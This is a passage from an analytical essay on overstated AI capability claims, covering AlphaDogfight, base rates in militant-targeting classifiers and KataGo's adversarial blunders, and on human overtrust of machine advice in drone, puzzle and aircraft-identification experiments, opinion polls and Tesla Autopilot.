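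Heron's software won mainly by flying straight at its opponent and shooting. Justin Mock, a DARPA fighter pilot who commented on the event, said it took shots that pilots "would never take" in training. That may be a real advantage, because the habits pilots learn in training aren't necessarily the best tactics in a war. But Mock also said the software often made a basic flying error and recovered because of its aim. The software had perfect information in the trial, which probably helps aiming more than any other skill, so the trial made its main strength look greater than it was.

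People at DARPA were publicly excited but careful. Breaking Defense's *AI Slays Top F-16 Pilot In DARPA Dogfight Simulation* (2020) quotes Mock on the "giant leap" and the software's "superhuman aiming ability", but also reports his warning that the trials were not "definitive". DARPA (2020) announced "great promise for future airborne combat systems". The programme manager, Colonel Daniel Javorsek, told Fortune (2020) that the result came with plenty of caveats and that pilots never trust simulation alone.

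C4ISRNET and Breaking Defense both included the most important caveat, that this was a simulation, in their headlines. Breaking Defense also mentioned the guns and the one-on-one format, but not the perfect information or the headset, so its readers could not have known how much easier the software's task was than a real pilot's.

DARPA then moved from simulation to the X-62A, a modified F-16 that software can fly. In September 2023 it flew mock dogfights against a crewed F-16, with safety pilots on board. DARPA and the Air Force announced the flights in April 2024 but did not say who had won. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* describes a test system that combined the aircraft with a digital environment for trying out new AI behaviour.

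In May 2024 the Secretary of the Air Force rode in the aircraft. Johns Hopkins APL, a laboratory that worked on the programme, presented the ride as a sign of increasing trust in autonomy. The ride shows that the secretary was willing to depend on the system with a safety pilot present. The dogfights are better evidence, because they show that AI can manoeuvre a real fighter close to another, which a sceptic in 2020 might well have doubted. But neither the ride nor the dogfights provide a real-world equivalent of the 5–0 score.

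### What "90% accurate" leaves out

People also repeat accuracy figures without the conditions they depend on. The most important condition is often the base rate, the share of the population that has the property the system is meant to detect. Suppose a classifier scans 1,000,000 people, of whom 30,000 are militants and the rest are civilians, and correctly classifies 90% of each group. It flags 27,000 militants, but also 97,000 civilians. Only about 22% of the 124,000 people flagged are militants.

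In general, if *p* is the base rate, *s* the share of militants the system recognises and *t* the share of civilians it recognises, then the share of militants on the list is

*ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *t*)).

The table keeps *s* and *t* at 90% and changes only the base rate.

| Militants in the population | Militants flagged per million | Civilians flagged per million | Share of the list who are militants |
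|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3% | 2,700 | 99,700 | 2.6% |
| 3% | 27,000 | 97,000 | 22% |
| 10% | 90,000 | 90,000 | 50% |
| 50% | 450,000 | 50,000 | 90% |

If a developer tests the classifier on equal numbers of militants and civilians, 90% of its flags will be correct, and the developer can honestly report that figure. When the classifier is run on the full population, only 22% of its flags are correct, so a commander who expects 90% overrates the list by 68 percentage points. Overall accuracy is no better guide, because a program that never flagged anybody would classify 97% of this population correctly.

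The list could still help analysts decide where to look first, because somebody on it is about seven times as likely to be a militant as a person picked at random. If they ran a second, equally accurate and fully independent check on everyone listed, 24,300 militants and 9,700 civilians would remain, and the share of militants would rise to 71%. A second check that used the same phone records would help much less, because it would repeat many of the same mistakes. A single check that still found 27,000 militants would have to classify about 99.7% of civilians correctly to produce a list that was 90% militants.

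An error rate measured among people already on a list, by contrast, is the share of that list who were wrongly included. If analysts check a random sample from another list of 124,000 names and find that 10% are civilians, then about 12,400 people on that list are civilians. The sample already reflects the base rate, so applying the formula to that 10% would count the base rate twice and greatly exaggerate the errors. The error rate of about 10% that journalists reported for Lavender, an Israeli system that lists suspected militants, came from this kind of check. Such a check is only as accurate as the analysts' ability to tell who is a militant, and it gives no information about militants missing from the list.

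### Better than which humans?

Kania recounts that in October 2016, when Microsoft announced that its speech recognition had passed human level, Andrew Ng, then head of research at Baidu, replied that Baidu had done so in Chinese a year earlier. The human error rate depends on how it is measured. Microsoft's figure came from professional transcribers, who got 5.9% of the words wrong in a set of recorded phone calls. In 2017 a team at IBM had people transcribe the same calls more carefully and measured 5.1%, so software could make fewer errors than the first group but more than the second. Microsoft's own system reached 5.1% later that year.

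In the AlphaDogfight final, the software won all five duels against one pilot, who was using unfamiliar equipment. A program that wins 55% of its fights would win five in a row about one time in twenty. Luck is unlikely to explain this result, because the pilot never fired a shot, but the score is weak evidence of how other pilots would have done, or how the same pilot would have done after a month of practice with the headset.

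*Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) presents much stronger evidence of superhuman play. Its program plays Generals.io, an online strategy game in which players cannot see everything their opponents do. During two months on the public ladder, where humans usually play the game, the program came first in all ten weekly rankings. It also beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18. The second match is less conclusive than it looks, because a program only as good as its opponent would win at least 32 of 50 games about 3% of the time, but this hardly matters given the other results. Still, far fewer people have devoted their lives to Generals.io than to Go, so its best players may be further from the limit of human ability.

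Preparation also matters. Shin spent months studying KataGo and earned a bonus of 50 million won (about $36,000) for each win. Banger had watched the software's earlier duels but had far less time to work out how to counter it. In a rushed comparison, the human result can reflect inexperience with the test.

Even a comparison with well-prepared experts usually measures how a machine does against opponents who play normally. Tseng and colleagues propose an additional standard, human robustness. A machine meets it if nobody can lead the machine into a losing blunder that a human would not make. KataGo is superhuman by the usual standard but fails this one. The usual standard is probably enough for a program that suggests Go moves to students, but a weapon needs to meet both because its opponents will look for ways to make it blunder.

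### Who gains from a bold claim

Companies have the most obvious interest in promoting these results. Heron Systems, which few people outside the field had heard of, beat Lockheed Martin in the trials in front of a large audience. Shield AI, another defence company, bought Heron in 2021 and later became a partner in the X-62A work. The victory was a real achievement, but a company in Heron's position has little reason to draw attention to the perfect information its program had.

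Programme offices need results to justify the next stage of funding. AlphaDogfight belonged to DARPA's Air Combat Evolution programme, which "seeks to increase trust in combat autonomy", according to a description reproduced in *AlphaDogfight Trials* (DeMay, White and colleagues, 2022). More trust is an improvement only if the system deserves it. To its credit, DARPA also planned to measure pilots' trust during flights in real aircraft, and its own staff supplied most of the caveats about the trials. Javorsek said AI had been "bang or bust" in the past, so he may have seen that disappointing the air force would hurt the programme more than leaving it cautious.

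Journalists have to fit a result into a headline, and "AI Slays Top F-16 Pilot" attracts more readers than a description of the simulator. Analysts who warn about a rival country's AI get more attention if the rival seems close to overtaking their own country. Even opponents of military AI can repeat the manufacturers' claims, because an unstoppable machine makes a more frightening campaign subject than an unreliable one. This can weaken their case, since frequent misidentification of people is a good reason to restrict a weapon, even one without superhuman abilities.

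A claim made from any of these motives may still be true. Researchers who find a flaw in a famous program also gain attention, for example, and the flaw in KataGo is real. But a motive is a reason to check the test conditions, which takes a few minutes for AlphaDogfight.

These stories follow a plot familiar from fiction and folklore. The Center for Public Integrity compared the dogfight to the legend of John Henry, the railway worker who races a steam drill, and Chinese strategists called the AlphaGo match a "great war of man and machine". In this plot, one human competes against one machine, which suggests that the winner will replace the loser. DARPA's programme instead aimed to have pilots and software fight together, with the pilot directing the wider mission. People who know AI mainly from films may also expect a machine that outfights a pilot to be able to plan a campaign, since film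 computers can usually do both.

Stories can also improve judgment. In 1983 Ronald Reagan watched *WarGames*, a film in which a teenager breaks into a military computer and nearly starts a nuclear war. He asked his top general whether anyone could really break in like that, and the general reported back that the problem was much worse than Reagan thought.

### When the bold forecasts come true

People who dismiss every bold claim as hype have also often been wrong. Kania (2017) notes that AI mastered Go at least a decade earlier than expected. Experts' forecasts of AI progress in mathematics later proved far too cautious. Ben Bell, Heron's co-lead, said the company's software was "not very good at flying at all" a week before the first AlphaDogfight trial. Less than a year later the software beat Banger, and three years after that AI was dogfighting in a real jet.

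The PLA strategists were also right that AlphaGo had done more than copy people. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) collects examples of AI systems that discovered strategies with no human precedent when their training rewarded success. One is move 37 of AlphaGo's second game against Lee, which went against centuries of conventional wisdom and gave human players new ideas to study. Players have since learned a great deal from such programs. After Shin's victory, the commentator Park Jung-sang said that even a three-stone handicap would have been difficult for a human without ten years of training with AI.

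Armed forces now use AI to support command decisions, as the US military does with its Maven targeting system. The strategists' forecast has therefore partly come true, but for reasons they could not have learned from AlphaGo's victory. Targeting depends heavily on recognising objects in images and combining reports from many sources, which Go does not test.

A correct forecast about AI in general also does not make a particular system good at the time somebody buys it. An army that bought a command system in 2017 because AI would be excellent by 2026 would have had to fight with the 2017 version in the meantime. General progress does not remove every known weakness either. KataGo became much stronger between the end of 2022 and May 2024. Its training in that period included the positions in which it used to blunder, but a new attacker still beat it more than half the time.

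## What people do when a machine disagrees with them

A machine's reputation matters most when its answer conflicts with a person's own, because the person then has to decide which to believe. Psychologists have set up this conflict many times, and two well-known results seem to contradict each other. In 2015 Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey found that people avoided a forecasting algorithm after watching it make mistakes, even if they had also watched it outperform a human. In 2019 Logg, Minson and Moore found that people gave advice more weight when they thought it came from an algorithm than from a person. They called this algorithm appreciation.

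People may start with a high opinion of a machine they know nothing about and lose it when they see the machine fail, which is roughly what the perfect automation schema predicts. Logg and colleagues found that professionals who made forecasts regularly took less notice of an algorithm's advice than other people did, which made them less accurate.

Seeing a machine fail does not always stop people from following it. In 2016 Robinette and colleagues had a robot guide 26 people through a building, and it guided half of them badly. Then an alarm sounded and artificial smoke appeared. All 26 followed the robot, although they could have left the way they had come in. They may have thought the robot had information about the fire that they lacked, or guessed that no researcher would put them in real danger.

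### The drone experiments

Alan Wagner, one of Robinette's co-authors, later worked with Holbrook, Holman and others on *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024), in which 135 people from a university controlled a simulated armed drone. Each participant saw eight aerial photographs for 650 milliseconds each, four with a symbol for enemies and four with a symbol for civilians. One photograph then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to remember which symbol it had carried.

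After the participant answered, a life-sized humanoid robot gave its opinion, either in the room or from a screen. The participant could keep the answer or change it, and then chose whether to fire a missile. Each person did this 12 times and never found out which answers were right. To make people take the task seriously, the researchers first showed them pictures of civilians, including children, and of the damage from a drone strike.

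The robot said that it could process such images but might be wrong, and that the participant would make the final decision. It could not actually process the images, and it disagreed with the participant in half of the trials, whether or not the participant was right. A second experiment repeated the task online with 423 American adults.

| | Experiment one | Experiment two |
|---|---|---|
| First answers that were right | 72.1% | 65.0% |
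| Answers reversed when the robot agreed | 1.2% | 2.2% |
| Answers reversed when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Decisions to fire or withdraw that went against the first answer, when the robot disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |
| Right answers after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

The last row covers only the trials in which the robot disagreed. UC Merced's press release, *Study* (2024), does not make this clear when it reports that the accuracy of final choices fell to about 50%. People almost always kept their answers when the robot agreed, so their accuracy over all trials was probably about 63% in the first experiment and 53% in the second.

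The participants still relied partly on their own judgment. If their first answers were equally accurate in all trials, the figures for experiment one imply that they abandoned about 53% of their right answers and 72% of their wrong ones when the robot disagreed. Holbrook and colleagues' statistical model also shows that people reversed wrong answers more readily than right ones in both experiments. But the same calculation for experiment two gives 70% of right answers and 62% of wrong ones, which is hard to reconcile with the model.

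People who rated the robot as more intelligent reversed their answers more often. In the second experiment, participants also rated how well they and the robot could do this particular task, from 1 (terrible) to 5 (perfect). On average they gave the robot 3.78 and themselves 2.85, and those who rated the robot further above themselves reversed their answers more often. This is unusually direct evidence that people who believe a machine is better than they are defer to it more.

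The evidence that the belief causes the deference is weaker. Participants gave their ratings after the task, so giving way to the robot several times may have led them to think it clever. The experiments also did not include a human adviser, and people who were unsure of what they saw might have given way just as often to a confident stranger.

Holbrook and colleagues suggest that people might reasonably have inferred that the robot was faulty, since it disagreed with them so often. But that inference was harder than it sounds. If a person with accuracy *h* and a robot with accuracy *m* make mistakes independently, they will disagree with probability

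*h*(1 − *m*) + *m*(1 − *h*) = ½ − 2(*h* − ½)(*m* − ½).

With *h* at 72%, a robot that was right 90% of the time would disagree in about four trials out of 12. About one time in six, it would disagree in six or more trials by chance. Somebody who felt they were guessing would expect even a perfect robot to disagree six times. Participants did feel unsure, rating their confidence in their first answers at about 55 on average on a scale from 0 to 100. In experiment one, the average was about 49 for the answers they later reversed.

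The participants overrated the robot, but they had little evidence of its accuracy except its own description of itself. The experiments show how people treat a machine whose accuracy they cannot check. A drone crew may also be unable to check, since nobody can always confirm who was in a building. But a crew would have training and other sources of information that the participants lacked, and Holbrook and colleagues say that their task bears no resemblance to real military procedures.

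The robot's appearance hardly mattered. In the second experiment, people reversed 67.9% of their answers when a talking humanoid disagreed, 68.9% when a talking machine with no human features disagreed, and 65.1% when the same machine gave its verdicts in a text box. They also thought the text-box version was about as intelligent as the humanoid.

In both experiments, people were less willing to change their answer from "civilian" to "enemy" than the reverse. Holbrook and colleagues infer that people may resist bad advice to do harm more than bad advice to hold back. That is mildly reassuring about civilians, but it would also mean that a faulty machine could lead soldiers to hold fire against a real threat.

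The team has since moved to virtual reality. Holbrook (2023) explains that it is difficult to stage a convincing emergency without endangering participants or raising concerns from an ethics board. According to a profile by UC Merced, the simulations include fires with heat, smoke and the smell of burning, and in one study more than half of participants delayed leaving because a robot told them to stay. Human form seems to matter more in these simulations, since people were significantly more likely to follow humanoid robots.

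### Cognitive surrender

Everyone in the drone task heard the robot's opinion, but participants in Shaw and Nave's *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (2026) could choose whether to consult an AI. The paper's three main experiments used seven puzzles that each have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

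Some participants had a chat assistant, built on GPT-4o, beside each puzzle. Hidden instructions made it give, at random, either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, with a short explanation. In the first experiment, 238 people had the assistant and 121 did not. Those who had it consulted it on slightly more than half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed 92.7% of its right answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones.

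Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", meaning the adoption of an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. They see AI as a third system of thought, alongside the fast intuition and slow deliberation that psychologists often distinguish. The experiments record people's answers but not how much thought went into them, so they do not really test that theory. A participant who worked through the assistant's explanation and made the same mistake would count as having surrendered.

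The 79.8% also includes people who would have been wrong anyway. Participants did not have to answer before they consulted the assistant, so nobody knows how often it changed their minds. Without the assistant, people got 54% of the puzzles wrong, and the puzzles are designed to lead people into the same mistake the assistant made.

Comparing accuracy with and without the assistant avoids this problem. In the third experiment, some of the 450 participants received 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer and learned immediately whether they had been right, so they can be compared with the rest.

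| Group | No assistant | Assistant right | Assistant wrong | All puzzles with assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment one | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% | about 51% |
| Experiment three, no bonus or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% | 49.6% |
| Experiment three, bonus and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% | 63.3% |

In experiment one, wrong advice lowered people's scores by about 14 points and right advice raised them by about 25, so an assistant that was wrong half the time improved their results overall. If people had followed the advice just as readily whatever the assistant's record, any assistant that was right more than about 36% of the time would have raised their scores. "Surrender" is a strange name for following advice that helps even when it is so often wrong, although it helped mainly because the puzzles trick so many people.

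The participants with a bonus and feedback solved more puzzles by themselves, so the same calculation puts their break-even point at about 53%. The assistant gave them no overall benefit. This fits the arithmetic of *h* and *m*, in which people who are better at a task need a better machine to benefit from it.

Time pressure made people less accurate whether the assistant was right or wrong. In the second experiment, a limit of 30 seconds per puzzle cut accuracy from 46.9% to 32.6% when people worked without the assistant. Among people who consulted the assistant at least twice, the limit cut accuracy from 80.0% to 71.3% when it was right and from 20.4% to 12.1% when it was wrong. With or without the limit, their accuracy was about 60 points higher when the assistant was right than when it was wrong.

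The effect on confidence is more worrying. In experiment one, people with the assistant were 77.0% confident in their answers on average, compared with 65.3% for people without it. The assistant raised confidence by almost 12 points but accuracy by only about five. Confidence did not fall significantly when more of the assistant's answers were wrong. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports a related effect, even when the advice was wrong and people had a financial reason to be accurate. This could be a problem for organisations that rely on staff to say when they are unsure.

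Participants who said they trusted AI more consulted the assistant more often and followed more of its wrong answers. As in the drone experiments, participants answered the trust questions after the task. People who did well on a short reasoning test followed fewer wrong answers in experiment one, probably because they could see that the answers were wrong.

Wharton Executive Education (2026) presents the findings as significant for anyone who manages people. However, the people who accepted four-fifths of the AI's mistakes had chosen to ask for help with trick questions, and researchers had given the assistant hidden instructions to answer wrongly. The figure therefore does not show how often staff accept an AI's mistakes in ordinary work. Without those instructions, a current assistant would get nearly all such puzzles right, and following it would be the best policy.

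### A little knowledge about AI

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) compared a machine adviser with a human one, which neither Holbrook's team nor Shaw and Nave had done. They tested 9,000 adults in the United States, Russia, China, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and the United Kingdom. Participants used the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail to decide whether it belonged to their own country or an enemy. They had five practice rounds with feedback and then ten real rounds, with seven or ten seconds to look at each aircraft.

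After each answer, most participants received a recommendation from an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst". The researchers described the adviser either as extensively tested and trained or as still being tested and trained. They chose at random whether its recommendation was right. Participants could then change their answer.

People changed their answers in 23% of the rounds with advice. This figure isn't directly comparable with the 58% in the drone task, which covers only disagreements. Random advice contradicts people about half the time, so if almost nobody changed an answer that the adviser had confirmed, people changed their answers in about 46% of disagreements.

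People changed their answers more often for a human adviser than for an AI when both had extensive testing and training, but more often for the AI when both were still undergoing it. Horowitz and Kahn suggest that people may regard even an unfinished algorithm as better than a half-trained analyst, which would mean they believe machines are superior to novices but not to experts. Rieger and colleagues found the same order of preference with simulated X-rays.

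Horowitz and Kahn expected people with no background in AI to be wary of it, people with a little to be overconfident, and people with a lot to be sensible. They measured familiarity (such as having heard about AI in the news), knowledge (two quiz questions) and experience (such as programming), and combined these into an index. The table shows their main result, which is how likely they estimated people with different AI backgrounds were to change their answer after AI advice, using statistical models.

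| Measure | Lowest score | Peak | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiarity | 19% | 29% | 22% |
| Knowledge | 22% | 25% | 16% |
| Experience | 20% | 25% | 18% |
| Combined index | 20% | 25% | 16% |

The curve has the shape that Horowitz and Kahn predicted, but it does not measure automation bias directly because it includes every change of answer, whether the advice was right or wrong. The drop from 25% to 16% could mean that people who knew a lot about AI rejected more bad advice, more good advice, or both. A separate analysis supports the first explanation for people who had done badly in the practice rounds. The share of their changes that led to the right answer rose from about 50% to nearly 70% as their background in AI increased.

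The right-hand end of the curve is also based on few people. Only 25 of the 9,000 answered both quiz questions correctly, and three-quarters of the sample scored below about 0.31 on an index that runs from 0 to 1. Background in AI explained very little of the difference between people who changed their answers and people who did not. Because the study did not assign people to learn about AI, those who know a lot about it may differ in other ways, such as being better at spotting wing shapes.

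The experiment provides some evidence about cause and effect because the researchers chose at random how to describe the adviser. Describing the AI as extensively tested made people about 1.7 percentage points more likely to change their answer. The description had a much larger effect on people with above-average trust in AI than on the rest, and it made little difference to those who distrusted AI.

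### Cadets and civilians

Soldiers might behave differently from the public. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026) gave the same aircraft task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the nine-country survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. They call the result the first experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population.

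The cadets were less inclined than the civilians to believe in machine superiority, but they weren't hostile to machines. When asked whether AI is on balance more accurate than humans, more cadets disagreed than agreed, by 6.9 percentage points, while civilians leaned towards agreement by 26.6 points. The cadets were also more worried that AI is dangerous, but they found it more exciting and less sinister, and their overall trust score was almost the same as the civilians' (0.61 against 0.59 on a scale from 0 to 1).

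Kahn and colleagues measured errors in the easier rounds, where a careful person could find the right answer from the picture. They counted following wrong AI advice as automation bias and rejecting correct advice as algorithm aversion.

| | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Trials in the comparison | 516 | 1,592 |
| Followed wrong advice, share of those trials | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Rejected right advice, share of those trials | 44.4% | 45.1% |
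| Predicted rate of following advice when it was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |

Kahn and colleagues describe the 3.9% and 9.0% as shares of all trials in which the AI contradicted the person, including those in which the AI was right and there was no wrong advice to follow. The last row gives the risk when the advice was wrong, adjusted for age, sex, practice scores, background in AI and opinion of AI. On either measure, cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as civilians.

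The cadets were also much better at the task. In the practice rounds, which had no time limit, they identified 77% of the aircraft correctly, while the civilians identified 52%, barely better than chance. A person who is guessing loses almost nothing by switching to somebody else's guess, so it is hard to call that switch a bias. The statistical model adjusts for practice scores, but five practice questions are only a rough measure of skill.

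The surveys were also three years apart. The civilians took part in 2022 and the cadets in May 2025, after ChatGPT had made AI familiar to millions of people. Kahn and colleagues argue that the aircraft task had not changed and that the average person still knew little about AI. That is a fair defence of comparing the two groups' skill, but a weaker one of comparing their opinions, because people asked in 2025 whether AI was more accurate than humans were judging different systems from those of 2022.

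The figures for algorithm aversion are the least reliable. Kahn and colleagues counted people as averse if they did not switch when the AI was right, and they acknowledge that some may have been confident in their first answer. A bigger problem is that the totals seem too large. The civilians completed 7,020 trials, about 45% of them with AI advice and half of them easy, so there were roughly 1,580 easy trials with AI advice. The table's total is almost the same, at 1,592, although random advice should have contradicted people in only about half of those trials. The cadets' total is too large in the same way.

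The comparison appears to include trials in which the AI and the person agreed. If so, many of the people counted as rejecting correct advice had already given the correct answer and had no reason to change it. The similar figures of 44.4% and 45.1% would then not show that cadets and civilians were equally averse to algorithms, or that either group was averse at all.

### Remedies and their side effects

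The cadet study did not test any training, although Defense One covered it under the headline *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026). Nobody took the task before and after a course, and West Point selects its cadets, so they may have differed from the civilians before they arrived. The cadets knew more about AI than the civilians, but in the statistical model neither background in AI nor opinion of AI predicted who would follow wrong advice. Something else about the cadets may explain their advantage, such as general military training or their skill at the task.

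Horowitz told Defense One that the result suggests training could be effective, and that the cadets' training is probably not representative of the military today. Surveys of serving officers cannot show whether the result applies to the wider military, because they measure what officers think of AI rather than what they do when it contradicts them.

A short course on AI could backfire. In Horowitz and Kahn's nine-country survey, people with a little background in AI deferred to it more often than people with none. If learning about AI causes that difference, an army that gave everyone an hour's introduction might turn many wary soldiers into overconfident ones. Practice at the underlying task seems safer. People with perfect practice scores changed their answers after AI advice about 18% of the time, compared with more than 25% for those who got every practice question wrong.

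Telling people how thoroughly a system has been tested also has mixed effects. The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often for an extensively tested adviser as for one still undergoing testing (8.5% against 4.6%), while the civilians hardly distinguished between them (11.7% against 11.4%). Kahn and colleagues see the cadets' response as a sign of good calibration, which it would be in real life if the description were true. In the experiment, the tested adviser was no more accurate than the other, so the cadets who responded to the description were relying on information unrelated to accuracy. Teaching officers to respect test results also makes it easier to mislead them with inaccurate results.

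Unlike a general statement about testing, a confidence figure for each recommendation would let people see which answers to check. Shaw and Nave proposed such figures for AI assistants but did not test them. Explanations are another common proposal, but Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, which found that explanations can increase misplaced trust if they are too simple or too demanding. Designs that got people to check the output independently worked better.

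A popular safeguard is to have users commit to an answer before they see the machine's, but this is clearly not enough. Every participant in the drone and aircraft experiments did this, and the drone participants still gave way in most disagreements. They may have given way more than the aircraft participants because they had to rely on their memory of a symbol that had vanished, while the aircraft participants could use the wings to confirm the answer. None of these experiments included a group that saw the advice first, so they cannot show how much the safeguard helped.

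Asking people for a first answer may also make them cling to a wrong one. In the aircraft task, participants were reminded on screen of their first answer when they had to give their final one, which could have discouraged them from accepting good advice. Still, first answers give an organisation a record of how accurate its staff are without the machine, which it needs in order to judge whether the machine is helping.

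Other designs make the advice slower or harder to get. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos reported in 2021 that people planning healthy meals relied less on wrong advice when they had to wait for it, ask for it or decide first. But people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance the most, and the designs mainly helped people who enjoy thinking hard. Shaw and Nave's participants also had to ask for advice, and they still followed most of the wrong answers they received.

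The best results came from paying people for accuracy and telling them immediately whether they were right. In Shaw and Nave's third experiment, people given both rejected 42.3% of the wrong advice, compared with 20.0% otherwise. They also followed slightly more of the right advice, 92.2% instead of 87.6%, so they had become more selective, not just more suspicious. Shaw and Nave always combined payment with feedback, so they cannot say which of the two mattered. Feedback also requires somebody to know the right answer soon afterwards. A radiologist may wait months to learn it, and an officer choosing targets may never find out.

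A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which Kahn and colleagues cite, found that people made more automation bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. The more accurate machine can still be the better choice. Suppose one machine makes 100 mistakes in 1,000 cases and its user catches half of them, while a more accurate one makes 20 and its user catches only two. The more accurate machine still leaves fewer mistakes uncaught, 18 instead of 50.

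## Where the public overrates machines, and where it underrates them

The researchers knew how accurate each machine in the experiments was because they had chosen its answers, but in ordinary life people often use machines whose accuracy nobody has measured. Surveys show what the public believes about AI, but finding out whether a belief is wrong requires comparing it with a particular system's record.

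### What people think AI can do

Americans are split over whether AI thinks better than people do. In July 2026 YouGov asked 1,110 of them to compare the two.

| Comparison | AI is better | AI is worse |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking, against the average person | 33% | 29% |
| Questions that need factual knowledge | 44% | 18% |
| Questions that need complex reasoning | 33% | 28% |
| Questions that need creativity | 25% | 37% |

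About as many people rated AI better than the average college professor (30%) as rated it worse (29%), and more people rated it above themselves than below. AI was rated better than Donald Trump by 52% and worse by 19%, and better than Joe Biden by 51% and worse by 17%. Democrats were more likely than Republicans to rate AI above Trump, so some of these answers probably express a low opinion of a politician more than a high opinion of AI.

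Nobody can mark most of the answers right or wrong because the questions are too broad. "Complex reasoning" includes research mathematics, where a model got a nearly perfect score two months later. It also includes planning a freelance project, where the best agents still do worse than a professional more than half the time.

People are less impressed by AI when asked about a specific task. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), a survey with Bentley University, found that Americans still think AI performs worse than people at every task Gallup asked about in both 2023 and 2026, including driving a car and giving medical advice. The share who think AI is the worse driver fell seven points over those three years, mostly because more people now think it drives about as well as a person. Medical Economics (2026) reports that only 17% of Americans trust AI as much as a human expert to diagnose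 health problems.

Answers about trust depend heavily on the wording. YouGov (2026) found in the spring that 47% of Americans trusted AI a great deal or a fair amount to provide accurate information. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found in March that 21% thought they could trust AI's information most or almost all of the time, while 49% said only some of the time. A person could honestly tell one pollster "a fair amount" and the other "some of the time". To tell whether that person overrates or underrates AI, we would also need to know how often the AI they use is right.

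The machine heuristic should lead people to see AI as impartial. Ipsos' *Conflicting Global Perceptions around AI present Mixed Signals for Brands* (2025) gives this some support, since 54% of people in its international survey trusted AI not to discriminate and only 45% trusted other people not to. In YouGov's spring survey, 32% of Americans trusted AI to make unbiased decisions and 23% trusted it to make ethical ones. These figures don't necessarily contradict Ipsos' because they include no comparison with people, and someone can doubt that AI is fair while thinking humans are worse.

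Regular use of AI seems to make people more confident that they understand it without teaching them much. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* surveyed 5,154 adults in the summer of 2026 and found that 82% of daily users said they understood the basics of how AI works. On average, daily users judged 49% of 12 statements about AI correctly, compared with 48% for all respondents. Guessing would have produced about the same score, unless the survey let people say they were unsure. This is a reason for concern because the people who deferred to AI most readily in the nine-country aircraft experiment were those with only a little background in it.

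### Capable, but not in charge

People can think highly of a machine and still not want it to make decisions alone. Quinnipiac asked people to suppose that an AI tool had proved more accurate than a human at reading medical scans. Only 3% wanted to rely on the AI alone, while 14% wanted only the human and 81% wanted both.

Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at Quinnipiac, sees the result as a sign of distrust. But the 81% may have chosen well, because a person who can tell when the machine is wrong will improve on its results. The 14%'s choice is harder to defend, because they would knowingly accept the less accurate reading.

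The Rutgers survey asked who should decide on parole, loans, job applications, college places and the order in which patients get a medical procedure. Fewer than one in ten people would leave any of these to an unsupervised AI, and about half (45% to 54%, depending on the decision) wanted no AI involved at all. People want more than accuracy from such decisions. A prisoner denied parole may also want reasons, and somebody to hold responsible if the reasons are bad.

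Whether people like or fear AI is a separate question from how capable they think it is. According to Gallup, 40% of Americans thought AI did more harm than good in 2023 and 39% thought so in 2026, although their opinion of its driving had improved in the meantime. Fear can even come from a high opinion of AI, since people who expect it to take over jobs presumably think it can do them. In Quinnipiac's poll, 80% of people were concerned about AI and 70% expected it to reduce the number of jobs.

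### Tesla's Autopilot

Autopilot is a driver-assistance system that steers a Tesla within its lane and adjusts its speed to the traffic. The driver must keep watching the road and be ready to take over. Engineers class this as Level 2 on a scale from 0 to 5, whereas a Level 4 car can drive without supervision under certain conditions. The name "Autopilot" suggests a more independent system, as does "Full Self-Driving Capability", Tesla's name for a more advanced package that in 2024 also required a supervising driver. "Autopilot" is arguably accurate, because aircraft autopilots need supervision too, but many car buyers may not know that.

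In *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, Kahn and colleagues quote an email that Tesla's then president, Jon McNeill, wrote after he tried Autopilot in 2016. "I got so comfortable under Autopilot that I ended up blowing by exits," he wrote, explaining that he had been busy with emails and calls. He added that this was not a recommended use. McNeill knew what the system required of him, and the marketing can hardly have misled him, yet he stopped paying attention after a spell of smooth driving.

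A driver's own experience is poor evidence about rare failures. Suppose a system, left unsupervised, would crash once every 10,000 miles. Someone who drives 1,000 miles a month has about a 74% chance of seeing no such failure in the first three months. Figures in the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) imply that human drivers have a crash serious enough to report about once every 250,000 miles. The hypothetical system would be about 25 times as dangerous as a human driver, but after three months most of its owners would still think it was perfect.

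A few weeks after McNeill's email, a Tesla on Autopilot hit a white trailer that the system had failed to distinguish from a bright sky. The crash killed the driver and was the first fatal one involving Autopilot in the United States. He had ignored several alerts to keep his hands on the wheel. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration later examined nearly a thousand crashes. It found that foreseeable misuse by drivers had apparently played a part in at least 13 fatal ones, and concluded that Autopilot's design was "not sufficient to maintain drivers' engagement".

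These findings show that some drivers relied on Autopilot to drive while nobody watched, which it could not do. They do not show that a driver with Autopilot is more dangerous than one without it, because a count of crashes means little without the number of miles driven.

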